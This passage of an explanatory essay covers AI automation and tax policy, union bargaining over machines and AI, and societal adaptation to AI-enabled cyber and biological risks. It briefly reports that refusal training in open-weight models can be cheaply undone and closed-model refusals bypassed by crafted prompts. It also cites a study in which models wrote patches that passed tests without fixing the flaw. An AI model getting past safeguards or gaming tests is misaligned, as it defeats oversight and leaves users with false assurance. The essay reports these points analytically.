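The choice of which technologies to develop also affects jobs. A developer can build AI that helps a radiologist read scans or AI that reads them without her. Workers can sometimes bargain over which kind an employer uses, but the choice also depends on prices.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo study this with a model that treats production as a list of tasks. The version in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) ranks the tasks, starting with those where people have the least advantage over machines. Firms give machines every task up to the point where a worker would be cheaper. If machines get cheaper, that point moves further along the list, and workers lose the tasks between the old point and the new one.

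This displacement reduces the demand for labour, but two other effects can raise it. Cheaper production lets firms sell more, so they need more people for the tasks that machines still can't do. People also invent new tasks, such as programming computers, where workers have an advantage over machines. According to earlier work by Acemoglu and Restrepo, new tasks did more to support workers in the four decades after the Second World War than they have recently.

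Automation's effect on workers depends on how much the machine lowers costs. A machine that halves the cost of a product may increase sales enough to create other work. One that is only slightly cheaper than the worker saves the firm almost nothing, but the worker still loses the task. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation", and taxes can encourage it.

Suppose a worker can do a task for $100 and a machine can do it for $115. Without taxes, the firm would keep the worker. Now add a tax of 25.5% on labour and 5% on the machine:

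| | Cost before tax | Tax | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | $100.00 | $25.50 | $125.50 |
| Machine | $115.00 | $5.75 | $120.75 |

The firm saves $4.75 by automating, although the machine uses $15 more in resources. The government collects $19.75 less in tax on the task, so taxpayers lose more than the firm gains.

The example in the table simplifies the real calculation, and the true gap is wider. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the labour tax as a share of what the employer pays, so a worker who takes home $100 costs about $134. Their capital tax applies only to the return on the investment, so a 5% rate adds only a dollar or two to the cost of a $115 machine.

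What happens to the worker matters more. The $15 is a loss to society if the worker's time is worth only $100 elsewhere, but automating wasted nothing if another employer would pay the full $125.50 for it. The Tax Foundation, an American group that studies taxes, similarly objects that the argument leaves out the productive things people do after a machine takes over their old task. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that partly answers this objection, which finds that the long-run earnings of people who lose their jobs fall by 5–25%.

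### The tax rates and what changing them might do

Acemoglu and colleagues' main estimate of the US tax rate on labour in the 2010s is 25.5%, or 33.5% if it includes the public benefits that people lose when they work. They put the effective tax rate on equipment and software at about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. Congress caused about half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s by letting firms deduct more of an investment's cost early on.

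Congress had started to phase out the most generous deductions, but a 2025 law permanently allowed firms to deduct the full cost of most equipment and software immediately. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates that this cut the rate on corporate-owned equipment from 10.8% to 3.3%, and on packaged software from 20.2% to 1.8%. These figures are not strictly comparable with the 5% in the example, which was calculated differently, but that 5% now looks too high, if anything. When a firm rents an AI service instead of buying equipment, the company that owns the servers can still take the deduction.

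Acemoglu and colleagues used their model to estimate the effects of other taxes, compared with the tax system of the 2010s. Their automation tax applies only to machines that take over tasks in which people still have an advantage. The last column shows the welfare gain as an equivalent rise in consumption.

| Policy | Labour tax | Capital tax | Automation tax | Employment | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
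| System of the 2010s | 25.5% | 10% | None | – | – |
| Best taxes in the model | 18.2% | 26.7% | None | +4.0% | +0.38% |
| Automation tax alone | 25.5% | 10% | 10.2% | +1.1% | +0.09% |
| Automation tax and slightly lower labour tax | 24.9% | 10% | 13.1% | +2.0% | +0.18% |

The gains in employment are substantial but those in welfare are small, and both depend on how strongly investors react to taxes. In a comment published with the article, the economist Eric Zwick notes that another study found the supply of capital about ten to twenty times as responsive as the model assumes. If that is right, high capital taxes would drive away much more investment and the best rate would be lower. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel disputes the premise that America taxes capital too lightly, and expects heavy taxes on AI to push its development abroad.

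An automation tax would also be hard to collect. Lawrence Katz, another economist who commented on the article, points out that tax officials can tell software from buildings, but not software that helps workers from software that replaces them. Some programs do both. Zwick expects firms to relabel their purchases to avoid the tax. An industry of consultants already helps them relabel parts of buildings as equipment to get faster deductions.

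Evidence from actual tax cuts is mixed. One study compared American counties that benefited more from faster deductions with counties that benefited less. Employment rose by 2% in the counties that benefited more, and wages did not change. Another study found that firms that bought more equipment because of the deductions hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. In France, automation increased employment in industries that faced foreign competition but not in others.

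These results are evidence against the simple view that cheap machines reduce employment. But a county can gain jobs because another loses them, and the losses among unskilled workers fit the task model's predictions. The studies also predate today's AI systems, which can do much more skilled work.

### Attempts to favour helpful or defensive AI

American law subsidises research heavily but mostly lets firms choose what to research. The Congressional Research Service puts the effective tax rate on corporate research at −47.2% after the 2025 law, so in effect the government pays part of the cost. A company can get this subsidy whether its AI assists radiologists or replaces them.

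Some programmes choose which technologies to support. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded ways to control and reverse gene editing through its Safe Genes programme. It also ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a prize contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The British start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme after Buterin's first essay on defensive technology, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit that interviewed him.

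Little evidence exists so far on whether such schemes reduce harm. Start-ups and prize entries are easy to count, but a start-up may fail, and a good defensive tool may never reach the people who need it. Government purchasing could help such tools reach them. For instance, a public hospital could ask for diagnostic software that shows doctors its reasoning, then compare its results with those of a similar hospital that bought a fully automatic system.

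### Whether governments can choose directions

Many people object that governments are bad at picking technologies. Officials may misjudge what will work, and dominant firms will lobby for their own products. Collingridge's work supports some of this caution. Genus and Stirling take his work to imply that a government should avoid lavishing subsidies and tax breaks on its favourites and should keep several options open.

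Governments already influence which technologies are developed, whether or not they mean to. A country that taxes labour at 25.5% and software at 2%, for example, encourages firms to replace people with software. The present system therefore isn't neutral, but officials who tried to choose a better direction might still choose a worse one.

Governments could start by changing general tax rates, which they can do without judging individual machines. In Acemoglu and colleagues' basic model, once the taxes on labour and capital are right, firms make the right decisions about automation without further guidance. When the model is extended to let firms choose what to invent, however, redirecting research can be justified even with the best taxes.

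General tax rates would do little to produce defences against rare disasters. A company has little reason to develop a vaccine for a virus that doesn't exist yet, since nobody will buy it until there is an outbreak. Governments or philanthropists have to choose such projects. The record of solar power suggests they can choose well when they know what they want and can measure progress towards it, as they could with a vaccine or an air filter.

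## Bargaining over how machines are used at work

Taxes and grants influence which machines firms find worth buying. A machine's effect on workers also depends on how their employer uses it, and a union can sometimes bargain over that. A modern union contract binds the employers who sign it, whereas nobody could hold every hosier to the agreements that the knitters of 1811 won.

### Selling the old rules

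Before 1960, work rules on the US Pacific coast docks limited how much cargo a crane could lift at once, fixed the number of men in a gang, and could require dockers to handle the same cargo more than once between truck and ship. The dockers' union leader, Harry Bridges, agreed to give up most of these rules. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), which the union signed with the port employers, let employers use labour-saving devices and freed them from having to hire "unnecessary men". For example, loading cargo by hand took a basic gang of nine and four extra men, and an employer who stowed the cargo by machine could do without the four.

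In return, the employers promised to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund for the dockers. With the $1.5 million already collected, the fund would total $29 million. It paid retirement benefits and topped up dockers' pay when the new methods cut their hours, but not when a recession did. If the fund ran short, the benefits would shrink, so the dockers bore the risk that machines would replace more work than expected.

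The agreement hardly restricted machines, but it made employers pay for introducing them. The Pacific union has mostly kept to this approach. According to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*, the union accepted automated terminals from 2008 in return for substantial benefits, and its contract still includes a pay guarantee.

### Limits on automated ports

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), a separate union that represents dockers from Maine to Texas, has tried harder to keep machines out. About 20,000 of its members struck for three days in October 2024, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. They won the promise of a 62% pay rise over six years, but no agreement on automation. Talks broke down the next month, and the ILA told its members that this was because the employers wanted to introduce semi-automation.

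The two sides settled in January 2025 and the members approved the deal in February. The contract, which the employers' group USMX has published, runs until September 2030.

| Technology | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and container equipment | Banned |
| Remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes | Banned |
| AI or automation for clerical work | Banned |
| New remotely operated yard cranes | Allowed, with at least one operator per crane when ships and trucks are both being served |
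| Most other new technology | Allowed once the two sides, or an arbitrator, have settled staffing |

The first ban covers only technology that is "devoid of human interaction", which is how the contract defines "fully automated". A yard crane can do part of its work alone, as long as a person controls it when it loads ships and trucks. The union cannot veto other technology. If the two sides cannot agree on staffing within 120 days, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. The process takes about seven months, plus the hearing.

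Lloyd's List (2025) reported that the employers had traded their automation demands for the new language on technology. They gave up full automation until 2030 but gained a policy against absenteeism and a way to introduce semi-automated cranes. Labor Notes reported that the Port of Virginia already had 116 such cranes and planned to add 36.

An employer who breaks the technology rules owes $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. gCaptain puts the salary of someone who watches a semi-automated crane at $100,000 to $150,000. A terminal that broke the rules by cutting 25 jobs at the top of that range could save $3.75 million a year in salaries, slightly more than the penalty. The dockers' right to refuse to work for an employer who won't admit a violation is probably a stronger deterrent.

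### Hollywood's AI clauses

When Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, many feared that studios would generate first drafts with AI and hire people only to revise them. Revision pays much less, as *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) explains.

Studios can still generate scripts with AI under the agreement that ended the strike. But according to the Writers Guild of America's *Know Your Rights* (2026), a writer who receives an AI-generated script counts as its first writer. Suppose an original script costs $100,000 and a rewrite costs $40,000. Without the clause, a studio could save $60,000 by giving the writer an AI draft to rewrite, but the clause makes it pay the full $100,000. Studios must also tell writers when material comes from AI, and they cannot make writers use it.

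The studios kept the right to use AI. The guild did not win a ban on training AI with its members' scripts and only reserved the right to argue that the law or the contract already forbids such training.

The 2026 agreement keeps these terms and adds one about training. Under the contract text from the WGA (2026), a company must notify the guild if it is paid to license scripts to an outside firm for training a commercial AI system that the public can use. The guild can then ask to meet about the licence, including "remuneration, if any", but it can't block the licence, and the clause doesn't guarantee writers any payment. A studio that trains its own model on its own scripts does not have to give this notice, though the guild can ask about a studio's use of AI at twice-yearly meetings.

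The two sides reached this agreement after about three weeks of talks, according to PBS's *Screenwriters union reaches four-year tentative agreement with Hollywood studios*. Most of the bargaining was about health insurance. The companies will put $280 million in new contributions into the health fund, according to the guild's summary for members (WGA, 2026). Writers accepted higher health costs and a first-year rise of only 1.5% in most minimum rates. The contract lasts until May 2030, a long time to keep the same AI clauses when AI is changing so quickly.

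### Robots at Hyundai

In June 2026, Hyundai Motor's South Korean union was preparing to use the threat of a strike to win job protections before the company deployed Atlas, a humanoid robot (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). The union later went on strike for a total of 60 hours. *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (The Korea Times, 2026) puts the lost production at around 55,200 vehicles.

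Hyundai and the union then reached a tentative agreement on 25 August, and members were due to vote on it six days later. Hyundai offered higher pay, bonuses and 500 new technical jobs, and agreed to share information on new projects with the union. None of the reported terms would stop it from deploying the robots. Lee (2026) says in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* that the company still had to address workers' fears about automation.

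Other unions have asked for a say in decisions about AI instead of a fixed rule. The American health-care provider Kaiser Permanente agreed to give an alliance of its unions such a say, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal*. This arrangement could adapt to new technology better than a list of banned machines, but it depends on managers taking the unions' advice.

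### Workers on the board

Codetermination laws give workers a say in company decisions, so they do not have to win it again in each contract. In Germany, employees can elect a works council at their workplace, which has rights over matters such as working hours, safety and changes in staffing. In many firms they also elect some members of the supervisory board, which appoints the executives and often must approve large investments.

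Some economists predicted that giving workers more power would drive investors away because of the hold-up problem. Once an owner has paid for a factory, workers can use that power to demand a larger share of its earnings, so an owner who expects this may not build it.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) tested the prediction using a change in German law. Until August 1994, even small stock corporations generally had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board. The reform exempted new corporations with up to 500 employees, but older ones had to keep their worker directors. The study compared corporations founded in the two years before the reform with those founded in the two years after. It also compared limited liability companies of the same ages, whose rules had not changed, to check that firm age alone did not explain the results.

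Worker directors made no clear difference to wages. Firms with worker directors had an estimated 50% or more extra fixed assets, such as buildings, equipment and patents, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. The estimates for fixed assets per worker were about as large and more precise, and were statistically significant when firms were compared within the same industry. The study is therefore good evidence that worker directors do not deter investment, and weaker evidence that they increase it. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020), which summarises the study's first version, presents the findings as more certain than the later revision does.

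This is weak evidence of what worker directors would do about AI. The study does not separate equipment that helps workers from equipment that replaces them, although it found no sign that employment fell. Most of the firms had fewer than 500 employees, and shareholders always held a majority on the board. The study also cannot measure the effect of works councils, which deal more directly with staffing.

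*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022), a wider review, suggests that codetermination has had limited effects partly because the laws give workers little authority. Codetermination may matter more in a crisis. The Economic Policy Institute's *Codetermination and power in the workplace* describes worker representatives who negotiated cuts in pay or hours to prevent layoffs during downturns. Such a bargain makes sense when the work will come back, as it usually does after a recession, but it would only postpone the layoffs if AI had taken over the work for good.

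### Where leverage comes from

Dockers are powerful because a few of them can stop a lot of trade. The ILA's strike halted container traffic at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*. Employers could not transfer the work of loading and unloading ships to an office in another country.

Automation reduces this power even before it eliminates any jobs. Suppose a strike costs an employer $10 million a week. If machines can keep 70% of the work going, the strike costs only $3 million a week, but the strikers lose as much pay as before. Labor Notes says port employers want automation partly for this reason. A limit on automation therefore protects the dockers' position in the next negotiation as well as their present jobs.

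Scarce skills used to give writers some of the same protection. In 2023 Michael Schur, a television writer on the guild's bargaining committee, worried that studios might tell writers "we don't need you" before the next talks in 2026. That did not happen, but according to the guild's 2026 summary, the industry had shrunk, which reduced the number of jobs. A strike threatens studios less when they already want fewer scripts, and it would threaten them even less if AI could write well enough.

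An employer can also move the work. Hyundai plans to use Atlas robots at its factory in the US state of Georgia, where the Korean union does not represent the workers. Much office work is easier to move than car production, since a firm can send it over the internet to another country or to an AI system.

Legal rights help workers who cannot stop production. A works council has a right to be consulted without a strike, and an arbitrator can impose terms that an employer has refused, though the arbitrator may also side with the employer. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) reports that an arbitration ruling showed how much employers were resisting the AI protections that Ontario's public-sector unions sought in 2026.

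Public and political support can affect how much a strike achieves. American presidents can intervene in port strikes, but Joe Biden promised in 2024 not to do so, and Donald Trump then backed the dockers' fight against automation before he took office. Many voters have reason to sympathise, since 71% of Americans in a Pew survey cited by Northeastern Global News expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. But people who expect job losses may not support a particular union's terms, and few groups of workers can count on a president's help.

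Most American workers have no union to negotiate for them. In 2024, about 10% of workers belonged to a union, and about 6% in the private sector. Membership is even lower in finance and in professional and technical services, which include many of the office jobs most exposed to AI.

The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* proposes bargaining for whole industries instead of one employer at a time. This would address a problem that defeated the croppers, because a firm that accepted limits on its machines would not have to compete with domestic rivals that had refused them. It would still have to compete with foreign rivals, and unions would first need enough power or legal backing to make employers negotiate.

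### Whether the clauses only protect insiders

Critics say these agreements protect people who already have good jobs, at the expense of customers and of people who would like such a job. The history of the docks partly supports them. The 1960 fund covered only men already fully registered. Partly registered "B" men worked on the same docks but could not claim its benefits, according to *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*. Young people who might have become dockers a few years later also got nothing.

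The ILA's contract also pays newcomers less at first. In its first year, new dockers earned $27 an hour while experienced ones earned $45. New dockers reach the top rate after four years if they work at least 800 hours in each. The union's "container royalties" are harder to defend. Shippers began paying these in 1960 to compensate dockers for work lost to containers, but dockers hired decades later still receive them. Labor Notes estimates that the new contract could add tens of thousands of dollars a year for each worker at the busiest ports.

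The cost to customers depends partly on how much automation would improve the ports. Port operators argue that American ports are falling behind more automated ones such as Rotterdam and Singapore, according to Fortune (2025). USMX's *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (2024) adds that most ports have little new land to build on, so they need to move more cargo through the terminals they have.

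The Pacific employers cite a study in which paid union hours grew more than twice as much at automated terminals as at others between 2015 and 2021. This suggests that automation can bring in enough cargo to create work, but the automated terminals may have been growing faster anyway, or may have taken cargo from neighbouring terminals. Not all employers are enthusiastic about automation. John Nardi, who heads an association of port employers in New York and New Jersey, has pointed to its enormous cost.

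Dockers' pay probably has little effect on prices. The ILA's president estimated that the new contract would cost employers at least $35 billion over six years, up from $18 billion for the previous one. The difference is about $2.8 billion a year. If the ports handled 20 million containers a year, that would add about $140 to each, or less than 3 cents a pair for a container of 5,000 pairs of shoes. This leaves out the delays and lost capacity that the limits on automation would cause.

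The critics are partly right, but the two dock agreements burden different people. The ILA's limits may cost customers more while keeping jobs open for new dockers. The 1960 agreement let customers benefit from cheaper shipping, but employers did not have to replace all the men who retired. Without either kind of agreement, the existing dockers would also have lost work and had less claim on the savings.

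If a machine really saves resources, its owner should be able to compensate the workers it displaces and still profit. The employers of 1960 evidently expected to do so. That makes a buyout easier to defend than a ban, at least where the workers are strong enough to demand a fair price. A dockers' contract doesn't help people who never got the chance to become dockers, and they would still need help finding other work.

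## Reducing harm from AI capabilities already in wide use

Nobody can bargain with everyone who has downloaded an AI model, as a union can with an employer. Once that many people have a capability, a society that wants less harm from it has to try instead to reduce the number of harmful uses (avoidance), the share of them that succeed (defence) or the damage they do (remedy).

### Why controls on models weaken

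Bernardi and colleagues want controls on AI models to continue, but they expect these controls to cover a shrinking part of the problem because training is getting cheaper. The computing for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. If the price had kept falling at this rate, the same model would have cost about $4,600 by 2026. By a 2024 estimate, 29 organisations had already trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3.

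A government that regulates every model above a fixed level of capability will therefore have to supervise more and more developers, and perhaps eventually people at home. It could instead regulate only the most capable models at any given time. That would keep the number of developers manageable, but older dangerous models would no longer be regulated, even though they would be as dangerous as before. Bernardi and colleagues think the second approach is more feasible, as long as society also adapts to the older models.

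The safeguards built into a model are unreliable too, and some developers release models without any. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and users of closed models can often get past a refusal with a carefully written prompt. Developers also lose control of models by accident, as when Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request.

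The first model to reach a new capability is still expensive, though, so controls can lengthen the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability. The extra time reduces harm only if someone uses it to adapt.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Avoidance can work by making a harmful act more difficult or by giving people more to lose by it. Bernardi and colleagues count prison sentences as avoidance, even though they come after the crime, because the threat of prison deters people.

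Suppose someone uses AI to fake recordings of an election candidate. A government can make this a crime, and social networks can require proof that an account belongs to a human. Cameras can attach a record of where a picture came from, which helps voters and journalists recognise fakes. If the manipulation succeeds anyway, officials can investigate openly and in extreme cases rerun the election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done after flawed votes. These measures can also undermine each other. A campaign that teaches people to distrust recordings, for example, makes it easier for a politician to dismiss a genuine one.

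Among potential cyberattackers, Bernardi and colleagues worry most about small groups such as terrorists, who have less reason than governments to fear retaliation. States have already shut down electricity grids in Ukrainian cities without help from AI. Governments can make such attacks rarer by agreeing to trace and prosecute attackers across borders. For defence, software companies can use AI to repair flaws, and targets can warn each other about attacks in progress. Remedies include backup power for hospitals, compensation for victims, and drills in which a city practises restarting its grid.

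Choosing among these measures takes a cycle of three steps. A society identifies and assesses a risk, then finds and compares possible responses, then carries out the best ones and measures whether they worked. The results inform the next assessment. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle.

The cycle needs information from several stages of a model's development and use. Reports of large training runs show where new capabilities may soon appear, and tests before release show what a model can do. After release, developers can report how people use it, and victims can report what went wrong. Even with all this information, a society can be slow to act. The main measures against smoking came decades after the harm was widely understood.

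Bernardi and colleagues offer their measures as illustrations and make no claims about whether they would work. Their framework helps identify possible responses, but evidence of whether those responses work has to come from practice.

### How much adaptation is enough

The expected loss from cyberattacks is the number of attacks multiplied by the share that succeed and by the average damage from each success. The figures below are invented.

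| | Attacks | Success rate | Damage per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | 1% | $1 million | $10 million |
| AI makes attacks ten times as common | 10,000 | 1% | $1 million | $100 million |
| Avoidance, defence and remedy halve each figure | 5,000 | 0.5% | $500,000 | $12.5 million |

The three measures together prevent seven-eighths of the loss, which would be impressive for any security programme, but the country still loses more than the $10 million it lost before. To get back to that level, it would have to cut each figure by about 54%. If AI also doubled the success rate, the loss after adaptation would be $25 million.

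Because the three figures are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the result. A hospital that can do little to keep attackers out can therefore get the same benefit from good backups, which may be much easier to arrange.

The average also hides rare, very large losses. A hundred successful attacks that each cost $1 million do about the same total damage as 99 that cost $10,000 each and one that costs $99 million. An insurer with enough customers might not mind which happens, but the victim of the largest attack might never recover. Measures that reduce the usual damage may do nothing about the worst case. Backups, for example, help a company if an attacker locks its files, but not if the attacker publishes its secrets.

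### Finding and fixing flaws in 2026

Bernardi and colleagues recommend giving defenders better AI than attackers can get, so that defenders find and fix flaws first. In April 2026 Anthropic started a large trial of this idea. Its Project Glasswing gives technology companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to search important software for exploitable flaws.

After someone finds a flaw in software, the people who maintain the software have to confirm the flaw and write a patch, a small update that repairs it. Users are protected only once they install the patch.

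AI has made software flaws much easier to find. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models could find fewer than 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the beginning of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026. By mid-November 2026 the year's public count of software vulnerabilities had reached 100,000, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Researchers knew of attackers exploiting 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%.

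The figure suggests that defenders could save a lot of work if they could predict which flaws attackers will want to exploit. The other 98.6% were not necessarily harmless, though. Some attacks go unnoticed, and some flaws may have escaped exploitation only because people patched them in time.

Large companies have managed to write many more fixes. Microsoft's monthly update in October repaired about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company fixed more than 1,200 in November.

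Open-source software, which anyone can use and alter, often depends on a few volunteers. Anthropic publishes a ledger of some of the flaws its models have found there. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes the state of the ledger on 2 November:

| Status | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
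| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Total, without duplicates and withdrawn entries | 5,276 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates from these figures that maintainers had fixed only 4%. It also found that Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings to its overall count since early September but marked only 15 more as fixed.

The reading by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, is probably too harsh. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with Anthropic's own dashboard, which counts 629 patched flaws, including some whose ledger entries don't yet show the patch. By this count, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported, which is still a low share after seven months. The ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their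 own products.

Much of the delay comes from checking. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but reviewed only about 6,000, and it said it did not have enough people to check the rest. It then let maintainers ask for unchecked reports and sent out nearly 5,000. Maintainers get these reports sooner, but they have to sort the real flaws from the false alarms themselves.

That can be a lot of work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he looked at, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. Other maintainers have complained of exaggerated warnings. According to an analysis that Cornelißen cites, Anthropic's model rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that highly.

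Carefully checking flaws before reporting them may help. Cornelißen runs a small project that verified each of 120 flaws before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. This is weak evidence, because he is describing his own project and it covered only 15 pieces of software, but it fits with Stenberg's experience.

Delay is risky because other people can find the same flaws. By November, Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 of its ledger entries as duplicates. VulnCheck thinks other researchers found and fixed these flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. If so, attackers with similar tools could have found them too. Only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic are known to have been exploited, so attackers have either rarely exploited them so far or done so unnoticed.

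### Whether AI can write the patches

If AI can find flaws faster than people can fix them, an obvious answer is to have it fix them too. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this in 2026 for the security company 1Password, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They asked two leading models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to repair six serious, complicated flaws. In some trials the model had one attempt; in others it could use test results to improve its patch or explore the code freely. The researchers also varied how accurate and complete their instructions were.

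A patch counted as a success only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change anything else the program did. Both models had low success rates. They often blocked only some of the known exploits, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw. Some patches also changed the program's behavior in ways that were easy to miss.

These flaws were difficult and the standard was strict, so the models would probably do better on ordinary ones. Newer models may also do better. But a bad patch can be worse than none, because the owner stops worrying about the flaw. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that engineers who know the code well still need to supervise the work, so AI would reduce the shortage of skilled people without ending it.

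### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026 a series of failures in the United States showed what can go wrong at the last stage, when organisations change the software and equipment they depend on. Some of the disruption was unrelated to AI. The organisations' explanations in the table come mainly from ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026).

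| Organisation | Explanation it gave | Reported link to AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November | New equipment overloaded an older network | None |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug | Rushed patches, according to a senator's office |
| National Security Agency (NSA), 17 November | Routine maintenance | Rushed patches, according to a senator's office |
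| Apple, 17 November | An internal update | None |

The FAA's account is the most detailed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated Attack* (2026) reports that the agency's older equipment became unstable after the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. Investigators identified two possible sources, including a site in Arkansas where technicians were installing a router. The agency stopped flights across the country for nearly five hours, and airlines cancelled about 12,462 of them. This was a failed upgrade, and nobody has reported that a security patch was involved.

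The evidence about the banks and the NSA is second-hand. Stanciuc reports that three unnamed people told the *Washington Sun* that bank executives and the NSA had privately blamed rushed fixes to flaws that AI had found. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports a similar explanation from a spokesperson for Mark Warner, the leading Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee. The public statements from Chase and the NSA are consistent with this explanation but do not confirm it.

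Many people suspected an attack, and the government added to the suspicion by changing its account. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, suggested on television that AI might have caused the grounding of flights, but told Congress he was "98 percent confident" that hackers were not involved. The FBI's deputy director testified that investigators had found no sign of malicious activity. *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (White House, 2026) took the same position.

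The rush to patch probably caused some of the outages, although the causes were still unclear when The Straits Times reported on them. There is no good evidence that an AI system or a foreign government caused any of them.

### What limits cyber defence

Anthropic alone has found thousands of software flaws that nobody has had time to check, so finding flaws is no longer the main limit. Open-source software lacks enough people to confirm and fix them. A company like Microsoft can write more than a thousand patches in a month, so the harder part may be getting its customers to install them safely.

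Installation is slow because a patch can break other software that depends on the part it changes, so careful organisations test each patch first. But waiting is dangerous too, because attackers can study a newly disclosed flaw and use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Few hospitals or town councils could match the effort at Bank of America, which Forlini reports had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Mythos had exposed.

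Partial patching may also reduce risk by less than the share of flaws it fixes. If a network has 20 flaws that would each let an attacker in, fixing 19 of them removes 95% of the flaws but still leaves a way in. Attackers will have to search for longer, and some will give up, but their success rate is unlikely to fall by 95%.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that the number of discoveries should peak and then decline as companies repair the underlying problems in their software. He compared the outages to closing a bridge to mend a crack. A decline is plausible for old code, which contains a limited number of flaws, but less certain for the software industry as a whole, because developers keep writing new code and better models may find flaws that today's models miss. Some repairs are also much bigger than a patch, such as replacing the encryption methods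 in which Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in December 2026.

Remedies deserve more attention than they get in this debate. During the FAA's failure, passengers lost a day but stayed safe because some radar and communications kept working and controllers followed established safety procedures. Mullin's main proposal was modest and sensible. He wanted companies to warn their customers before a large update so that they could prepare, though he did not plan to require it.

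The 2026 figures cover flaws, patches and outages, but not whether successful attacks became rarer or less damaging, which the third step of the cycle is supposed to measure.

### Biological defence

A biological attack requires materials as well as knowledge, so defenders can control access to the materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening is a form of avoidance, and it works equally well whether the attacker learned the method from an AI model or a textbook.

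Screening has to be nearly universal, because an attacker can order from whichever supplier screens least carefully. Screening can also fail. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. This suggests that, at the time, a list of companies that screened would have greatly overstated how well people were protected.

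Early detection gives people more time to respond. If cases of a new disease double every three days and laboratories notice it 12 days earlier, health officials face one-sixteenth as many cases when they begin to act. They then need supplies such as masks, drugs and vaccines, which governments can stockpile. A stockpiled vaccine helps only against diseases that someone expected, whereas a good mask offers some protection against almost any airborne disease.

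Countries differ a great deal in their resilience to harm from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of experts under Yoshua Bengio, judges that measures to build resilience are uneven and largely untested. Even a rich country can have basic gaps. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) suggested that Australia might benefit from stronger medical stockpiles, screening of purchases that could be used in chemical or biological weapons, and more training in responding to attacks with such weapons.

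### Measuring readiness

Gandhi and colleagues used Australia to test a method for measuring how ready a society is for the risks of advanced AI. They note that developers test what a model can do but rarely examine the places where people will use it. The same model might be more dangerous in a country with weak hospitals and old computers than in one that has prepared.

Gandhi and colleagues' framework has three categories. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that make harm more likely, coping capacity covers the resources for dealing with an emergency as it happens, and adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies that reduce the risk. None of these can be measured directly, so they suggest indicators for each.

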